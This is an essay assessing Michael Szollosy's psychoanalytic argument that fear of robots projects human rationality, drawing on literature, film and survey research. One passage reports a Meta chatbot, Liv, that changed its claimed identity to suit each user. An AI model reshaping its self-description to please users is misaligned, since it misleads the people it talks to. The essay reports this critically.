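# Michael Szollosy's "Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots"

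## The article, its author and the idea of projection

In *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, Michael Szollosy (2016) asks why films, novels and newspapers so often show robots as monsters, whatever their builders designed them to do. He argues that these monsters are projections. People take what they dislike or dread in themselves, above all an unfeeling rationality, and see it in the machine. Fear of robots is therefore at least partly fear of what human beings are becoming. Szollosy uses "robot" loosely to include cyborgs, artificial intelligence and remotely operated machines, because he thinks the public does not tell them apart.

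Szollosy came to the subject from literature. His profile on the robotics news site Robohub, *Michael Szollosy*, gives his post as research fellow at Sheffield Robotics, with a place in the University of Sheffield's psychology department, and lists more than a decade of teaching English literature and literary theory. His doctoral thesis at Sheffield, *Surviving Our Paradoxes* (2002), drew on the psychoanalysts Melanie Klein and Donald Winnicott to discuss British magic realist novels, especially Angela Carter's. The thesis already contains much of the robot article's argument that the Enlightenment's idea of reason leaves people feeling unreal, and that the remedy is ambivalence, which means holding good and bad feelings about the same thing at once. Szollosy reached this diagnosis before he applied it to robots. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is useful context for his claim that an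 excess of reason underlies the Terminator.

In *Why Are We Afraid of Robots?*, a book chapter with an earlier version of the argument, Szollosy (2015) recalls that engineers at Sheffield's robotics centre asked him this question because they did not want people to misunderstand their work. He tried out some of the ideas at a conference in London in August 2013. The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript of the article in April 2014, accepted it in February 2016 and published it online later that month under the label "Open Forum". The print version followed in 2017.

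Szollosy draws on material familiar to filmgoers and newspaper readers of the time: the Terminator films, *Blade Runner* and the Philip K. Dick novel it was based on, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the Borg of *Star Trek*, the computer HAL 9000, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". He also takes four headlines from the British press. One is about weapons that choose their own targets, and another is about a vacuum cleaner that "attacks" a South Korean woman's hair. The other two, about a bionic ear and a prosthetic limb, both include a comparison to the Terminator. The sample is small, but it illustrates his puzzle well, because an artificial arm is very unlike a killer cyborg.

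Szollosy conducts no surveys, interviews or experiments, and he doesn't count how many fictional robots are hostile. He treats the images themselves as "a wealth of evidence" about what people actually fear. That is a big step, because studios and tabloid editors choose what sells, and plenty of people enjoy a Terminator film without coming away afraid. Close reading of films can show which monsters a culture keeps producing, but polls would be needed to find out whether the public shares the fear.

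Szollosy grants some validity to several psychoanalytic explanations other than projection. The robot may stand for death or annihilation, or for the loss of oneself in a collective, which is an easy way to read the Borg, who absorb their captives into a single mind. It may be the "dead mother" described by the French psychoanalyst André Green, an empty figure who cannot respond to a child's feelings. It may also be the father of Freud's Oedipus complex, who stands for law and social reality, or the child who comes back to destroy its parent, which Szollosy thinks is more important. He admits that a critic's choice among these will depend on the critic's theoretical leanings. He claims that projection takes in many of them and also accounts for how deeply these monsters frighten modern audiences. This is generous to the other explanations, but it makes projection hard to test against them,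 and he names no kind of robot story that would count against it.

### How projection works

In psychoanalysis, projection means attributing one's own feeling, wish or trait to someone or something else. Szollosy takes the idea mostly from Klein and her followers, and describes it as a sequence. A person first splits off, in fantasy, part of the self, such as a violent wish or a hatred. The person then places that part in a container, which can be another person, an object, a symbol or an idea. Without the hatred, the self can seem pure and wholly good. But the hatred now seems to come from the container, so the container starts to look like an attacker.

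In Szollosy's account, projection creates an enemy but still helps to manage anxiety, because a known threat is easier to bear than an unknown. The 2015 chapter gives the example of a baby who cannot tell what is going on inside his mother. When he is frustrated, he imagines his own anger inside her. This gives him a sort of mastery, because he now knows what she contains, having put it there himself, but it also makes him expect her to attack him.

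Szollosy's clearest example of projection in adults is scapegoating. A group that will not admit its own violent impulses attributes them to a minority, concludes that these people hate "us" and are out to get "us", and decides that it must destroy them before they strike. In the chapter he gives the same account of European imperialists, who imagined that unexplored continents were full of savages while they themselves plundered and committed genocide. The projection kept their intentions looking noble and gave them a reason for the violence.

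The robot example Szollosy develops most fully is Rick Deckard, the hero of Dick's novel, a bounty hunter who tracks down escaped androids. Deckard thinks of the android as "a solitary predator", though he himself works alone and kills for a living. Dick's narrator adds: "Rick liked to think of them that way; it made his job palatable." In the chapter, Szollosy also discusses Mercerism, the religion of Deckard's world, whose followers may kill only "The Killers" but are free to decide who the Killers are. Deckard decides they are the androids, so his own killing seems to him a reasonable response to violence from outside.

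Deckard is a good example, though perhaps not quite of what Szollosy wants to show. If he *likes* to think of androids as predators because it makes the work bearable, he already half knows what he is doing, which is closer to making an excuse than to an unconscious process. Dick also invented the example on purpose. He can show Deckard projecting onto androids, which tells us something about Deckard, but this isn't evidence that the novel's readers or the audience of *Blade Runner* do the same.

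Szollosy says that some projection is part of ordinary development, but that too much can cause four kinds of harm. People who project excessively can feel empty or dead inside, or feel that they are in pieces. They may put their projections into an unsuitable container, one that cannot return them in a useful form, and end up more isolated or persecuted. They may also suffer depersonalisation, a sense of not being real, which psychoanalysts often compare to feeling like an automaton. Szollosy sees the same deadness in the soulless robots and zombies of popular fiction, and the same fragmentation in severed robot limbs that keep moving by themselves.

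That last step combines two different claims. A film robot's violence is supposed to be what people have put into it, while its inner deadness is supposed to be what people feel *afterwards*, having put too much of themselves elsewhere. To interpret the same monster in both ways, one has to assume that a culture's monsters depict the after-effects of projection as well as its contents, and Szollosy doesn't argue for this.

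The harms closely match those Klein (1946) described in *Notes on some schizoid mechanisms*. She held that excessive splitting weakens the self because the mind ties aggression to power, strength and knowledge, so a person who expels aggression also loses some of these. But Klein inferred this from the analyses of individual adults and children, and she was trying to explain schizophrenia, among other things. Szollosy offers no evidence that cinema audiences are in a comparable state.

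### The unsuitable container

Szollosy gives the unsuitable container a single bullet point in the 2016 article. It was half of his argument in the 2015 chapter, which explains how the idea is meant to work.

Taipale (2026), in *Potential communications*, traces a change that Wilfred Bion, a follower of Klein's, made to her theory. For Klein, the whole process took place in the fantasy of the person projecting. Bion turned it into a kind of communication with a real second person. The infant screams, the mother takes in the distress and bears it, and her response gives it back in a form that the infant can tolerate. Szollosy relies on this account, although Bion is missing from his chapter's reference list. He writes that a good enough mother holds on to the bad parts of the baby and "decontaminates" them, which teaches the baby that its fantasies are not real.

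Szollosy argues that when a machine looks human, people feel drawn to treat it as a person, which includes projecting into it the good parts of themselves that they use to empathise and make contact. In his account, the robot gives nothing back, so those parts feel lost and the person feels depleted and slightly unreal. People then recoil, refusing to put anything good into the robot and instead projecting into it what they want to be rid of, their hatred and destructive wishes, after which it seems to persecute them. Deckard is again the example. He hates his electric sheep, which he has to tend as if it were alive, because "It doesn't know I exist".

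Szollosy thinks projection also explains the uncanny valley. This is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's hypothesis that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect likeness suddenly repels them. In Szollosy's view, people are tempted to project onto near-human robots in particular, which is why these robots can disappoint them.

In the chapter's version, the problem is an absence of response. This makes it easier to test than the article's version, because a robot that answered people convincingly should frighten them less. Jones (2021), in *Projective Anthropomorphism as a Dialogue with Ourselves*, points out that designers already make companion robots responsive. Paro, for example, makes eye contact and behaves differently depending on whether someone strokes it gently or roughly. It responds more than an electric sheep does, but it is doubtful that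 this is enough to "contain" anything in Bion's sense.

The idea that a robot is an unsuitable container for projections might explain unease around a humanoid robot in a laboratory, but it leaves open why so many films feature murderous robots. The account describes what happens when a person meets a robot, whereas a film audience only sees the Terminator on a screen. A figure on a screen cannot return a viewer's projections, but that is also true of a human murderer in a film.

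### Other things "projection" can mean

Jones distinguishes the main mechanisms that psychologists call projection. Freud considered it a defence in which people see a fault in others so as not to see it in themselves. Social psychologists also describe a simpler cognitive bias, in which people attribute their own traits, good or bad, to others, not necessarily to protect themselves. Jones cites a 1998 review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues, who judged that research supports the bias well but the Freudian defence rather poorly. Carl Jung, unlike Freud, saw projection as a route to self-knowledge, because he thought people could become conscious of a hidden side of themselves only by first seeing it in someone else.

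Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits or motives to something that is not human. Unlike projection, it requires no disowned wish. Jones describes one theory in which people anthropomorphize because knowledge of humans comes to mind most easily, because they want to explain what the thing is doing, and because they want company.

A person might expect robots to be ruthless for any of three reasons. If the cause is Freud's defence, she has some ruthlessness of her own that she cannot face, and the belief brings her relief. If it is only the bias, she assumes the machine shares her habits, as she might assume a stranger does, and gets no relief. If it is anthropomorphism, she need not be ruthless herself, because she may have known ruthless people and have no other model of a powerful mind. All three would lead to the same film about ruthless robots. Szollosy needs the defence, or something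 close to it, because he claims that people fail to recognise the violence as their own. On Baumeister's reading of the research, that version has the least support.

Jones also proposes an idea, "projective anthropomorphism", an unconscious bias towards anticipating humanlike characteristics in robots. It is as if the whole species had taken the personality test in which psychologists ask people to draw a human being, and had drawn an automaton. The idea is similar to Szollosy's but milder. For Jones, people project desires as well as anxieties, possibly including the desire for immortality, and what they project need not be anything they are ashamed of.

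### Klein's term, and Freud's absence

Szollosy uses the term *projective identification* in almost the opposite sense to Klein. For him, it means placing a good part of the self in another so as to identify with it there. In nationalism, his example, people put qualities such as their own resilience into a leader or a symbol, and the shared attachment holds them together as a group. He also treats projective identification as the basis of empathy. He calls the hostile case, which is the one that matters for robots, simply "projection".

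But Klein introduced the term for the hostile case. She says that the infant, in fantasy, expels the bad parts of itself into its mother in order to injure her, control her and take possession of her. The mother then "is felt to be the bad self", and a persecutor. Klein called this the prototype of an aggressive relation to others. She adds that people also project good parts, and that a child needs to do so to form good relationships, which gives Szollosy some support. Later Kleinian writing gives him more. In his survey *Projective Identification*, Young (2012), who co-supervised Szollosy's thesis, quotes analysts who call the mechanism the earliest form of empathy, and he himself finds it in nationalism, racism and fan clubs. He also quotes the analyst Elizabeth Spillius, who says the dominant tendency has been to keep the term for bad qualities.

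The argument still holds reasonably well despite this. If anything, Szollosy could have made it more strongly, because his robot monster fits Klein's original description better than a national flag does. People project their own hatred into the monster and can then see nothing else in it.

The article names Freud in its title and credits him with introducing projection, but its reference list contains none of his work. The list does include Klein, Bion, Green and Christopher Bollas, a later analyst who wrote about things people know unconsciously without ever having thought them. (The 2015 chapter lists Freud's essay "The Uncanny".) The omission matters because a remark Freud made in 1922 bears directly on the argument. In a passage that Young quotes, Freud wrote that jealous and paranoid people do not project "into the blue", where there is nothing of the sort already. The jealous husband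 he described had picked up on his wife's real, though unconscious, unfaithfulness and magnified it enormously, which kept him from noticing his own.

In Szollosy's account, nothing in the robots themselves attracts the projection. The evil robot, he writes, is "nothing more than our own violence, anxiety, hatred and fear" in a mechanical cage. That is fair for the Terminator, which doesn't exist. It is less clear for Dick's androids, since the one Deckard has in mind really has killed its master in the story. For a machine that has actually been built, Freud's version of projection leaves open whether people have invented the danger or exaggerated a real one.

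## From Frankenstein's monster to the Terminator: the argument that robot monsters are ourselves

Szollosy's reading of robots as projections depends on a historical argument about monsters in general. He doesn't number its steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The monsters that an age invents record what people in that age are anxious about.
2. Monsters changed around the time of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Earlier Gothic ghosts haunted old castles, whereas later monsters come out of laboratories or live among ordinary people.
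3. Robot monsters show cold logic, efficiency and a lack of feeling, and people fear these qualities in themselves.
4. People project this fear, so they see the coldness in the robot instead.

Szollosy concludes that fear of robots is, at least in part, fear of our own rationalist selves.

### What monsters can record

Many critics who study monsters would accept the first premise. Its best-known statement is a 1996 essay in which the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen proposed "a method of reading cultures from the monsters they engender", a phrase that appears in *The Final Judgement in "Monster Culture"*. Szollosy doesn't cite Cohen but reads monsters the same way, taking vampires to stand for repressed sexuality and zombies for mindless consumption.

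Even if monsters do reflect anxieties, a critic needs some way of telling which ones, because one monster will usually support several readings. In GW Today's *Delight of the Living Dead*, Cohen himself attributes the popularity of zombies to a wish for an enemy that people can destroy "without tough moral questions or qualms of conscience", which has nothing to do with shopping. The same wish could also explain the popularity of robot monsters, since a hero can shoot any number of them without becoming a murderer. A film studio would find this useful whatever its audience felt about reason.

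One way to test Szollosy's argument is to compare countries. In 2018 the Royal Society, in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, contrasted the aggressive machines of Western fiction with those of Japan, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, add Astro Boy, a robot hero of Japanese comics whom the foreign ministry named as its envoy for safe overseas travel. These examples are a problem for Szollosy's argument because Japan is about as scientific and industrial as Britain. If science and industry make people feel mechanical, and feeling mechanical makes them imagine Terminators, Japanese fiction should have many of them too.

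Barthelmess and Furbach suggest two other causes. One is that the Abrahamic religions forbid people to act like God by creating life, while Shinto has no such rule. The other is that industrialisation made life worse for European workers but raised living standards in Japan. Both explanations are rather broad, but they predict a difference between the countries without relying on projection. However, Barthelmess and Furbach also mention that the robotics researcher Karl MacDorman compared Japanese and American university staff and could not show any difference in their attitudes to robots, possibly because his subjects were all highly educated. If the same were true of the wider public, it would be a problem for the first premise, because people in the two countries would be telling very different stories about robots while feeling much the same about them.

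### Out of the castle

Szollosy's examples of the older Gothic are *The Castle of Otranto* and *The Monk*. His examples of the newer kind are Dracula, Frankenstein's creature, and Mr Hyde, who emerges from inside a respectable doctor. Dracula moves to London, but he also resembles the older kind because he is an ancient aristocrat with a castle. The Royal Society's full review, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, shows that artificial monsters are much older than these books. In Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos patrolled Crete and threw stones at invaders. Medieval rumour credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bronze head that could answer any question, in stories that end with mishaps and the head's destruction. Barthelmess and Furbach retell the legend of the golem, a clay man whom a Prague rabbi made to protect the Jews of the ghetto, and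 who ran amok when the rabbi forgot to deactivate him for the Sabbath.

A weaker version of the premise is still true. After 1818 the artificial monster gradually became a standard figure, and science replaced magic and the gods as the usual way of making one.

Isaac Asimov called the resulting fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex. He disliked the plot, and Barthelmess and Furbach explain that he devised his three laws of robotics to get away from it. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Szollosy accepts that the complex exists and finds it in *Blade Runner*. The android Roy Batty tracks down his creator, Tyrell, and demands "more life". Deckard, trying to convince Rachael that she is an android too, recites one of her private childhood memories, in which she watched a spider build a web outside her window and a hundred baby spiders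 hatched from an egg in it and ate their mother.

Szollosy allows that these scenes repeat the familiar Freudian story of children who destroy their parents, but he thinks *Frankenstein* adds that people also fear the quality in themselves that enabled them to make the monster. He draws this idea from the Romantics. Goethe, Byron and Percy Shelley made a hero of Prometheus, who defied the gods, and Mary Shelley's subtitle calls Victor Frankenstein "the modern Prometheus". Szollosy thinks the Romantics admired this figure's ambition but were ambivalent about him, because they also saw where ambition and devotion to science might lead. Oancea's *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between Goethe's poem, which celebrates the defiance and omits the punishment, and Mary Shelley's novel, which dwells on the misery that follows.

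How far Shelley meant to condemn ambition is open to dispute. Kakoudaki (2018), in *Unmaking People*, argues that the scientist who overreaches and plays God comes from the revised edition of 1831, in which Shelley added Victor's remorse and wrote of "unhallowed arts". In the 1818 text, she says, Victor is merely short-sighted and overzealous. This goes a bit far, since the Victor of 1818 already warns his listener that knowledge is dangerous. But she is right that the usual reading concentrates on how Victor made the creature and neglects the fact that he then abandoned it.

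### Monsters with feelings

The creature is a poor model for the Terminator. His violence begins with that rejection. He learns to read, studies history and *Paradise Lost*, and asks Victor for a companion. He turns to murder only after people have driven him away, and tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Kakoudaki considers him the most fully alive character in the book, and the only one who isn't trying to escape feeling.

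Szollosy could answer that Victor is the cold one. Victor says that while working he lost "all soul or sensation" except for his one pursuit, which fits the idea that people fear turning into Frankenstein. But the projection argument requires the coldness to end up in the monster, and in the novel it doesn't. Victor puts disgust into the creature instead. Oancea points to the scene in which the creature reads Victor's journal, finds a detailed description of his own "odious and loathsome person", and comes to see himself that way. This is very close to what Klein meant by projective identification. Szollosy could have used it, although his account would then have been about rejection, with little role for reason.

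*R.U.R.* seems at first to fit Szollosy's argument better. In Čapek's play, a factory on a remote island makes artificial workers who feel no pain and have no emotions. Governments buy them as soldiers. People stop working and then stop having children, and eventually the robots kill everyone but Alquist, who runs the factory's physical plant and respects manual labour. Szollosy reads the play as a response to mass industry and the mechanised killing of the First World War. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, agrees, and adds that Čapek's humans become more like machines as the robots become more capable. Čapek's own comments strongly support Szollosy's argument. He told his London critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The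 Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he complained that the world had replaced his organic robots with metal ones, which he called "the true flesh-of-our-flesh of our age".

But in the same column Čapek described his own robots as "insurgent" and "striving for a soul". Bolton (2024) notes in *Prove You're Not a Robot* that a company scientist has given a few hundred of them upgrades, including irritability, and that the robots announce their revolt in a manifesto addressed to the "Robots of the world!" The word "robot" is related to *robota*, which could mean the labour that serfs owed to their lords. Radius, who leads the revolt, tells a sympathetic human, "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." These robots become dangerous as they begin to have feelings.

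If the play is about a workers' revolt, we don't need projection to explain the fear in it, since a factory owner who fears the people he exploits may understand them perfectly well. One could still argue that Radius gets his wish to be a master from Domin, the factory's director, who dreams of making all humanity an aristocracy with mechanical serfs. But then the problem is the love of power that humans have put into the robot, more than an excess of reason.

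*Blade Runner* causes the same difficulty. Batty wants to live, grieves for his friends and finally saves Deckard's life. But the story partly supports Szollosy, because it makes empathy the mark of a human being and then casts doubt on whether humans have much of it. Oancea notes that in Dick's novel the empathy tests for androids have become so strict that some humans might fail them. This is a fear of human coldness, but Dick shows it openly in his human characters and did not need to disguise it as a robot.

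### What could count against the theory

Szollosy's description of robot monsters changes. He first writes that they are not "guided by hatred or vengeance" and that their pure calculation makes them so frightening. A little later he says they are also containers for "irrational violence" and the desire to dominate. Both calm robots, which represent reason, and furious ones, which represent animal impulse, therefore confirm his theory.

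On a more charitable reading, Szollosy may mean that people are frightened by human violence carried out with a machine's cold patience. This describes the Terminator well, but it doesn't describe Batty or Shelley's creature, two of his main examples.

The theory would be easier to test if it predicted who should be afraid. People whose work and routines have left them feeling like machines should fear robots more than other people do. This test would be imperfect, because a defence mechanism is supposed to hide the feeling from the person who has it, so a questionnaire might miss the people who have it. Szollosy doesn't suggest any such test.

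### Why killer robots look human

Szollosy treats the shape of film robots as evidence of projection. Citing Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of AI, he points out that gun-carrying soldiers on two legs would be about the least efficient way for a superior machine intelligence to wipe out humanity. Szollosy argues that films keep showing these soldiers because "they are us". We look at the robot as if into a mirror and see an empty, violent, rational shell.

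The Royal Society gives three plainer reasons why imaginary machines look human. People take human beings as their model of intelligence, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. These machines also usually do jobs that humans do. Finally, film and television need bodies, which human actors can supply. Newspaper editors have a further reason, since readers recognise a picture of the Terminator at once but not a picture of software.

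Szollosy counts HAL 9000 among the robot monsters, though HAL is little more than a lens and a voice. That he is still one of the most famous of these monsters is evidence against the idea that robots frighten people by reflecting the human form.

Szollosy can fairly reply that projection doesn't exclude these other explanations. A director may need actors, and the audience may still see itself in them. But "they are us" then has to explain something that the need for actors doesn't. The best candidate is that these humanlike figures, as Szollosy says, lack any feeling.

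Even the blank face may have begun as stagecraft. Bolton repeats a remark by Jana Horáková, an essayist in the book he is reviewing, that the first robots theatregoers saw were people pretending to be robots. In the prologue of *R.U.R.* the robots dress like everyone else, and Čapek's stage directions ask for abrupt movements, expressionless faces and a fixed stare. In the later acts they wear uniforms with brass numbers on the chest, and Bolton observes that this gives the actors more freedom in how to play them. An actor in ordinary clothes needs another way to show the audience that he is playing a robot, and a blank face is an easy one.

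Oancea gives Szollosy some support by citing the political theorist Charles Rubin, who argues that usefulness is a weak reason for building robots in human form and that imagination explains the choice better. Victor Frankenstein wonders whether to start with something simpler, but he is so elated by his first success that he decides to make a man. This suggests that people want to see themselves in what they create. Victor's motive, though, sounds more like vanity than self-disgust.

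### Fear of the self, or fear of a rival

Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches a conclusion much like Szollosy's by applying Cohen's seven theses on monsters to AI. However, Tlili misstates one thesis as saying that fear of the monster "is really a fear of the self", when Cohen's sixth heading, as listed by Professor Ramos's Blog in *Monster Theory* (2018), is "Fear of the Monster Is Really a Kind of Desire". Tlili's paper therefore isn't evidence that Cohen's theory supports Szollosy. If anything, Cohen's heading points to a gap in Szollosy's argument, because he says very little about why people enjoy robot monsters and leaves the good qualities that they project into robots for "another study".

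Tlili's examples also stretch the idea. He includes people who fear that they lack the skills to use AI, and people who worry about relying on it too much. These people know that their anxiety is about themselves, so they have disowned nothing. His example of bias is more interesting because an algorithm trained on data about human behaviour can reproduce human prejudice, so people really have put something bad of their own into the machine. Someone who finds the prejudice there is making a correct observation, with no fantasy involved.

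Oancea's hypothesis is almost the reverse of Szollosy's. He argues that robots frighten us because they lack something human, whereas she thinks people see AI as a threat only when it challenges the definition of being human, for instance by making art. She compares Frankenstein with Ovid's Pygmalion, a sculptor whose ivory statue comes to life and marries him. Both men long for their creation to live, but only Frankenstein recoils when it does. Oancea explains this partly by how the statue is welcomed, and partly by rivalry. Pygmalion has no reason to compete with his wife, while Frankenstein's creature is stronger than he is and wants a mate, with whom it might found a new species.

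This is persuasive about the two stories, but it counts against Oancea's hypothesis. A statue that turns into a woman challenges the definition of being human about as much as anything could, yet she frightens nobody. The two cases seem to differ in whether the maker keeps control, as Oancea herself proposes elsewhere in the article. Talos and the Terminator are also frightening without raising the question of what a human being is. Still, her view has an advantage over Szollosy's, because it offers a reason why people might be uneasy about machines that don't seem cold.

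### Friendly chatbots

Today's chatbots are fluent, polite and often warm, so they are hard to explain with a theory about unfeeling monsters. In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) apply the ideas of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to ChatGPT. Lacan's "big Other" is the authority that people imagine behind language, law and social rules. His "subject supposed to know" is the analyst as patients imagine them, someone who already has the answer to their problems. Black and Johanssen argue that users treat ChatGPT as both. Users can type any question into an empty box and always get an answer, so they credit ChatGPT with more knowledge than it has.

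On this account, people do project onto AI, but they project knowledge and authority. This can lead to fear, because someone who believes the machine knows everything may avoid it in case it learns what *they* know. Black and Johanssen call such responses paranoiac, which brings them close to Szollosy. But these people fear a machine that knows too much, and it need not be cold or violent.

They also differ from Szollosy on what invites projection. In his 2015 chapter, people recoil from a humanlike machine because it gives nothing back. Black and Johanssen quote the analyst Bruce Fink, who says patients find it easier to use an analyst as a "blank screen" when the analyst seems less distinct. A chatbot can be both responsive and indistinct. In December 2024 the journalist Karen Attiah published her conversation with Liv, a Meta chatbot that described itself as black and queer. Liv had told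 another user about its Italian-American roots. When Attiah brought up those roots, Liv disowned them and asked whether the admission disgusted her. Liv gave plenty back, but it seems unsettling because it so readily became whatever the user appeared to want.

Black and Johanssen rely on a few conversations and online posts, and they didn't interview users. Part of their argument depends on the chatbot's mistakes, which they think show that the all-knowing authority is a fiction. Most of the failures they list, such as those in mathematics and spatial reasoning, are from versions up to GPT-3.5. Later models are far more capable, so if Black and Johanssen are right, the illusion should now be harder to dispel.

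Szollosy could say that people fear the calculation beneath a chatbot's surface warmth. That may be true, but then a friendly machine would confirm his theory as readily as a ruthless one. The suspicion doesn't have to be a projection, either. When Black and Johanssen asked ChatGPT why its developers had made it respond in such a humanlike way, one reason it gave was to make users more likely to return. A chatbot's account of its makers' motives is weak evidence, but a company that sells a chatbot has an obvious interest in making it likeable, and a user who feels manipulated by it may be right about the company.

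## What the public fears, and whether fiction is the cause

Szollosy's argument depends on the claims that people project their own faults onto machines and that the public fears robots in the way films suggest. He can't establish either claim by watching films. Psychologists and pollsters have collected evidence on both, though few had his theory in mind.

### Experiments on projection

The 1998 review by Baumeister, Dale and Sommer favoured the bias over Freud's defence, but Baumeister had already helped to propose a replacement for Freud's account. *Stereotypes Focus Defensive Projection* (Govorun, Fuegen and Payne, 2006) describes this replacement. In it, people who try not to think about a fault of their own tend to think about it more, so it comes to mind readily when they judge someone else. They then see the fault in others, but only as a side effect, and seeing it there need not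 make them feel better.

Later experiments did find that projection brought some relief. Schimel, Greenberg and Martens (2003), in *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function*, gave people false test results saying that they had either a lot of repressed anger or only a little. Those told they had a lot saw more anger in a stranger who behaved ambiguously. If they had the chance to rate the stranger, they also had the fewest angry thoughts afterwards, judging by how they filled in incomplete words. In a second experiment, people who were told they were dishonest, and who could then attribute dishonesty to someone else, later described themselves as especially honest.

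This does support the defensive version. But the participants were judging other people, and they had just learned from the test exactly which fault they supposedly had, whereas Szollosy assumes that cinema audiences are unaware of theirs.

The four studies by Govorun and colleagues may be more useful for thinking about robots, because they tested whether stereotypes influence projection. In one, 108 students read an ambiguous description of another student, either a black man called Tyrone or a white man called Eric. Some had first read that students who volunteer for experiments late in the term are academic underachievers. These students rated Tyrone less intelligent than the others did, but no more hostile, and their opinion of Eric was no different. In another study, students who recalled an intellectual failure of their own were quicker to agree that the stereotype of student athletes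 includes stupidity. Recalling an acquaintance's failure had no such effect, so just thinking about failure was not enough.

If people do the same with machines, the ruthless film robot is a ready-made stereotype that determines which of their faults they project. This would explain better than Szollosy does why people see coldness in robots and not, say, laziness. It would also reverse part of his argument, because the monsters would have to exist before audiences could project onto them.

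The psychologist Phebe Cramer defends the psychoanalytic view. In *Seven Pillars of Defense Mechanism Theory*, Cramer (2009) describes a method of scoring defences in the stories people tell about pictures. When an experimenter harshly criticised college students' stories, their later stories contained more projection. In a study of 120 children, the ten-year-olds who best understood projection used it least, which she takes as evidence that it works only outside awareness. (If so, readers who find Szollosy convincing should become a little less afraid of robots. Somebody could easily check.)

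Cramer's scoring counts any ominous person, animal or object the storyteller adds as a sign of projection, along with themes of pursuit and escape. *The Terminator* would get a high score whether its writers were projecting or were just writing a thriller. Her method therefore can't show that robot stories come from projection, since it is based on the assumption that frightening stories do.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment that looked for projection onto a real AI system. In it, 300 Americans made nine economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In the 100-token problem, they gave away 27 tokens on average and expected the AI to give 32, but it gave 49. In every problem,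 the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. Individuals also projected their own tastes. For each extra token that someone gave away in the 100-token problem, their prediction for the AI was about a third of a token higher. People with more experience of AI projected about as much as everyone else, and a second group of 300 projected to a similar degree when predicting other people's choices.

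This is good evidence that people project onto machines, but it supports the bias and says nothing for the defence. Nobody needs to disown a preference for keeping 73 tokens. It also led people to expect an AI that was *less* generous than the real one simply because they were less generous themselves, with no sign of horror at it. (The opposite happened in a prisoner's dilemma, where they expected cooperation about half the time and GPT-4o cooperated in 10% of cases.)

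Szollosy's narrower claim, that a robot's lack of feeling repels people, has better support. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched videos that made them more or less inclined to believe that robots could have a conscious mind. Those more inclined to believe this expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and were more interested in a robot companion, even though they saw conscious robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness. That fits poorly with Oancea's idea that people fear AI when it challenges the definition of being human. But the two groups thought the robots about equally dangerous to people's safety and jobs. Seeming to lack a mind made robots less appealing but didn't make them seem more violent, and Szollosy's account of the robot as a monster requires both effects.

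### Does science fiction make people afraid?

Fiction could frighten people without any projection, by teaching them what to expect from robots. The best current overview is Pintér's *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025. The several surveys it covers have rather different results.

The strongest evidence that fiction matters comes from Liang and Lee (2017), who used a representative 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults. About 26% reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction tended to be more afraid, even after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. Similarly, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans that those who consumed more science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Viewers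 of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

Neither survey shows that the films caused the attitudes. People who already worry about machines may seek out films about them, or something else, such as general anxiety, may explain both. Baylor University's 2017 news release *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* reports that "technophobes", over a third of the people in its study, were more likely to have anxiety-related mental health problems. Opposing autonomous weapons is also a political position that someone can hold without fearing robots.

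In a representative American survey by Brewer and colleagues (2022), watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often talked about technology with others. Some respondents mentioned the Terminator or HAL 9000 when they described AI, but only 11% referred to science fiction at all.

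People who do mention the films may not be taking them literally. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain, and found that participants often used science fiction ironically or as shorthand for a view they already held. The groups were discussing genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, so we can't assume the same is true of robots. The finding is still a reason for caution about Szollosy's headlines, because someone who compares a prosthetic arm to the Terminator may be joking.

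Pintér points out that there are few experiments and no long-term studies that follow the same people. In one experiment, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used text and pictures, some of them from films, to present AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. The presentation affected people's views on supporting or banning AI development. This shows that opinions can shift in the short term, but it doesn't show what decades of fictional killer robots have done. Another study questioned 128 engineering students after they had watched films, but Pintér notes that we don't know what they thought beforehand.

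### What people say they are worried about

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports an American survey in which people worried more about ordinary dangers from AI than about the film plot of robots becoming sentient. The survey measured concern on a scale from 1 to 7. AI influencing elections averaged 5.34, and AI manipulating people into giving up information averaged 5.26. Robots becoming sentient averaged 4.42, slightly below the threat to jobs, though 22% of respondents were still "extremely concerned" about sentient robots.

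Both of the top worries involve people using machines against other people. Szollosy might welcome this, because it means people see human malice behind the technology. But they see it openly and in *others*, such as fraudsters and political campaigners, and someone can fear fraud without suppressing a wish to commit it.

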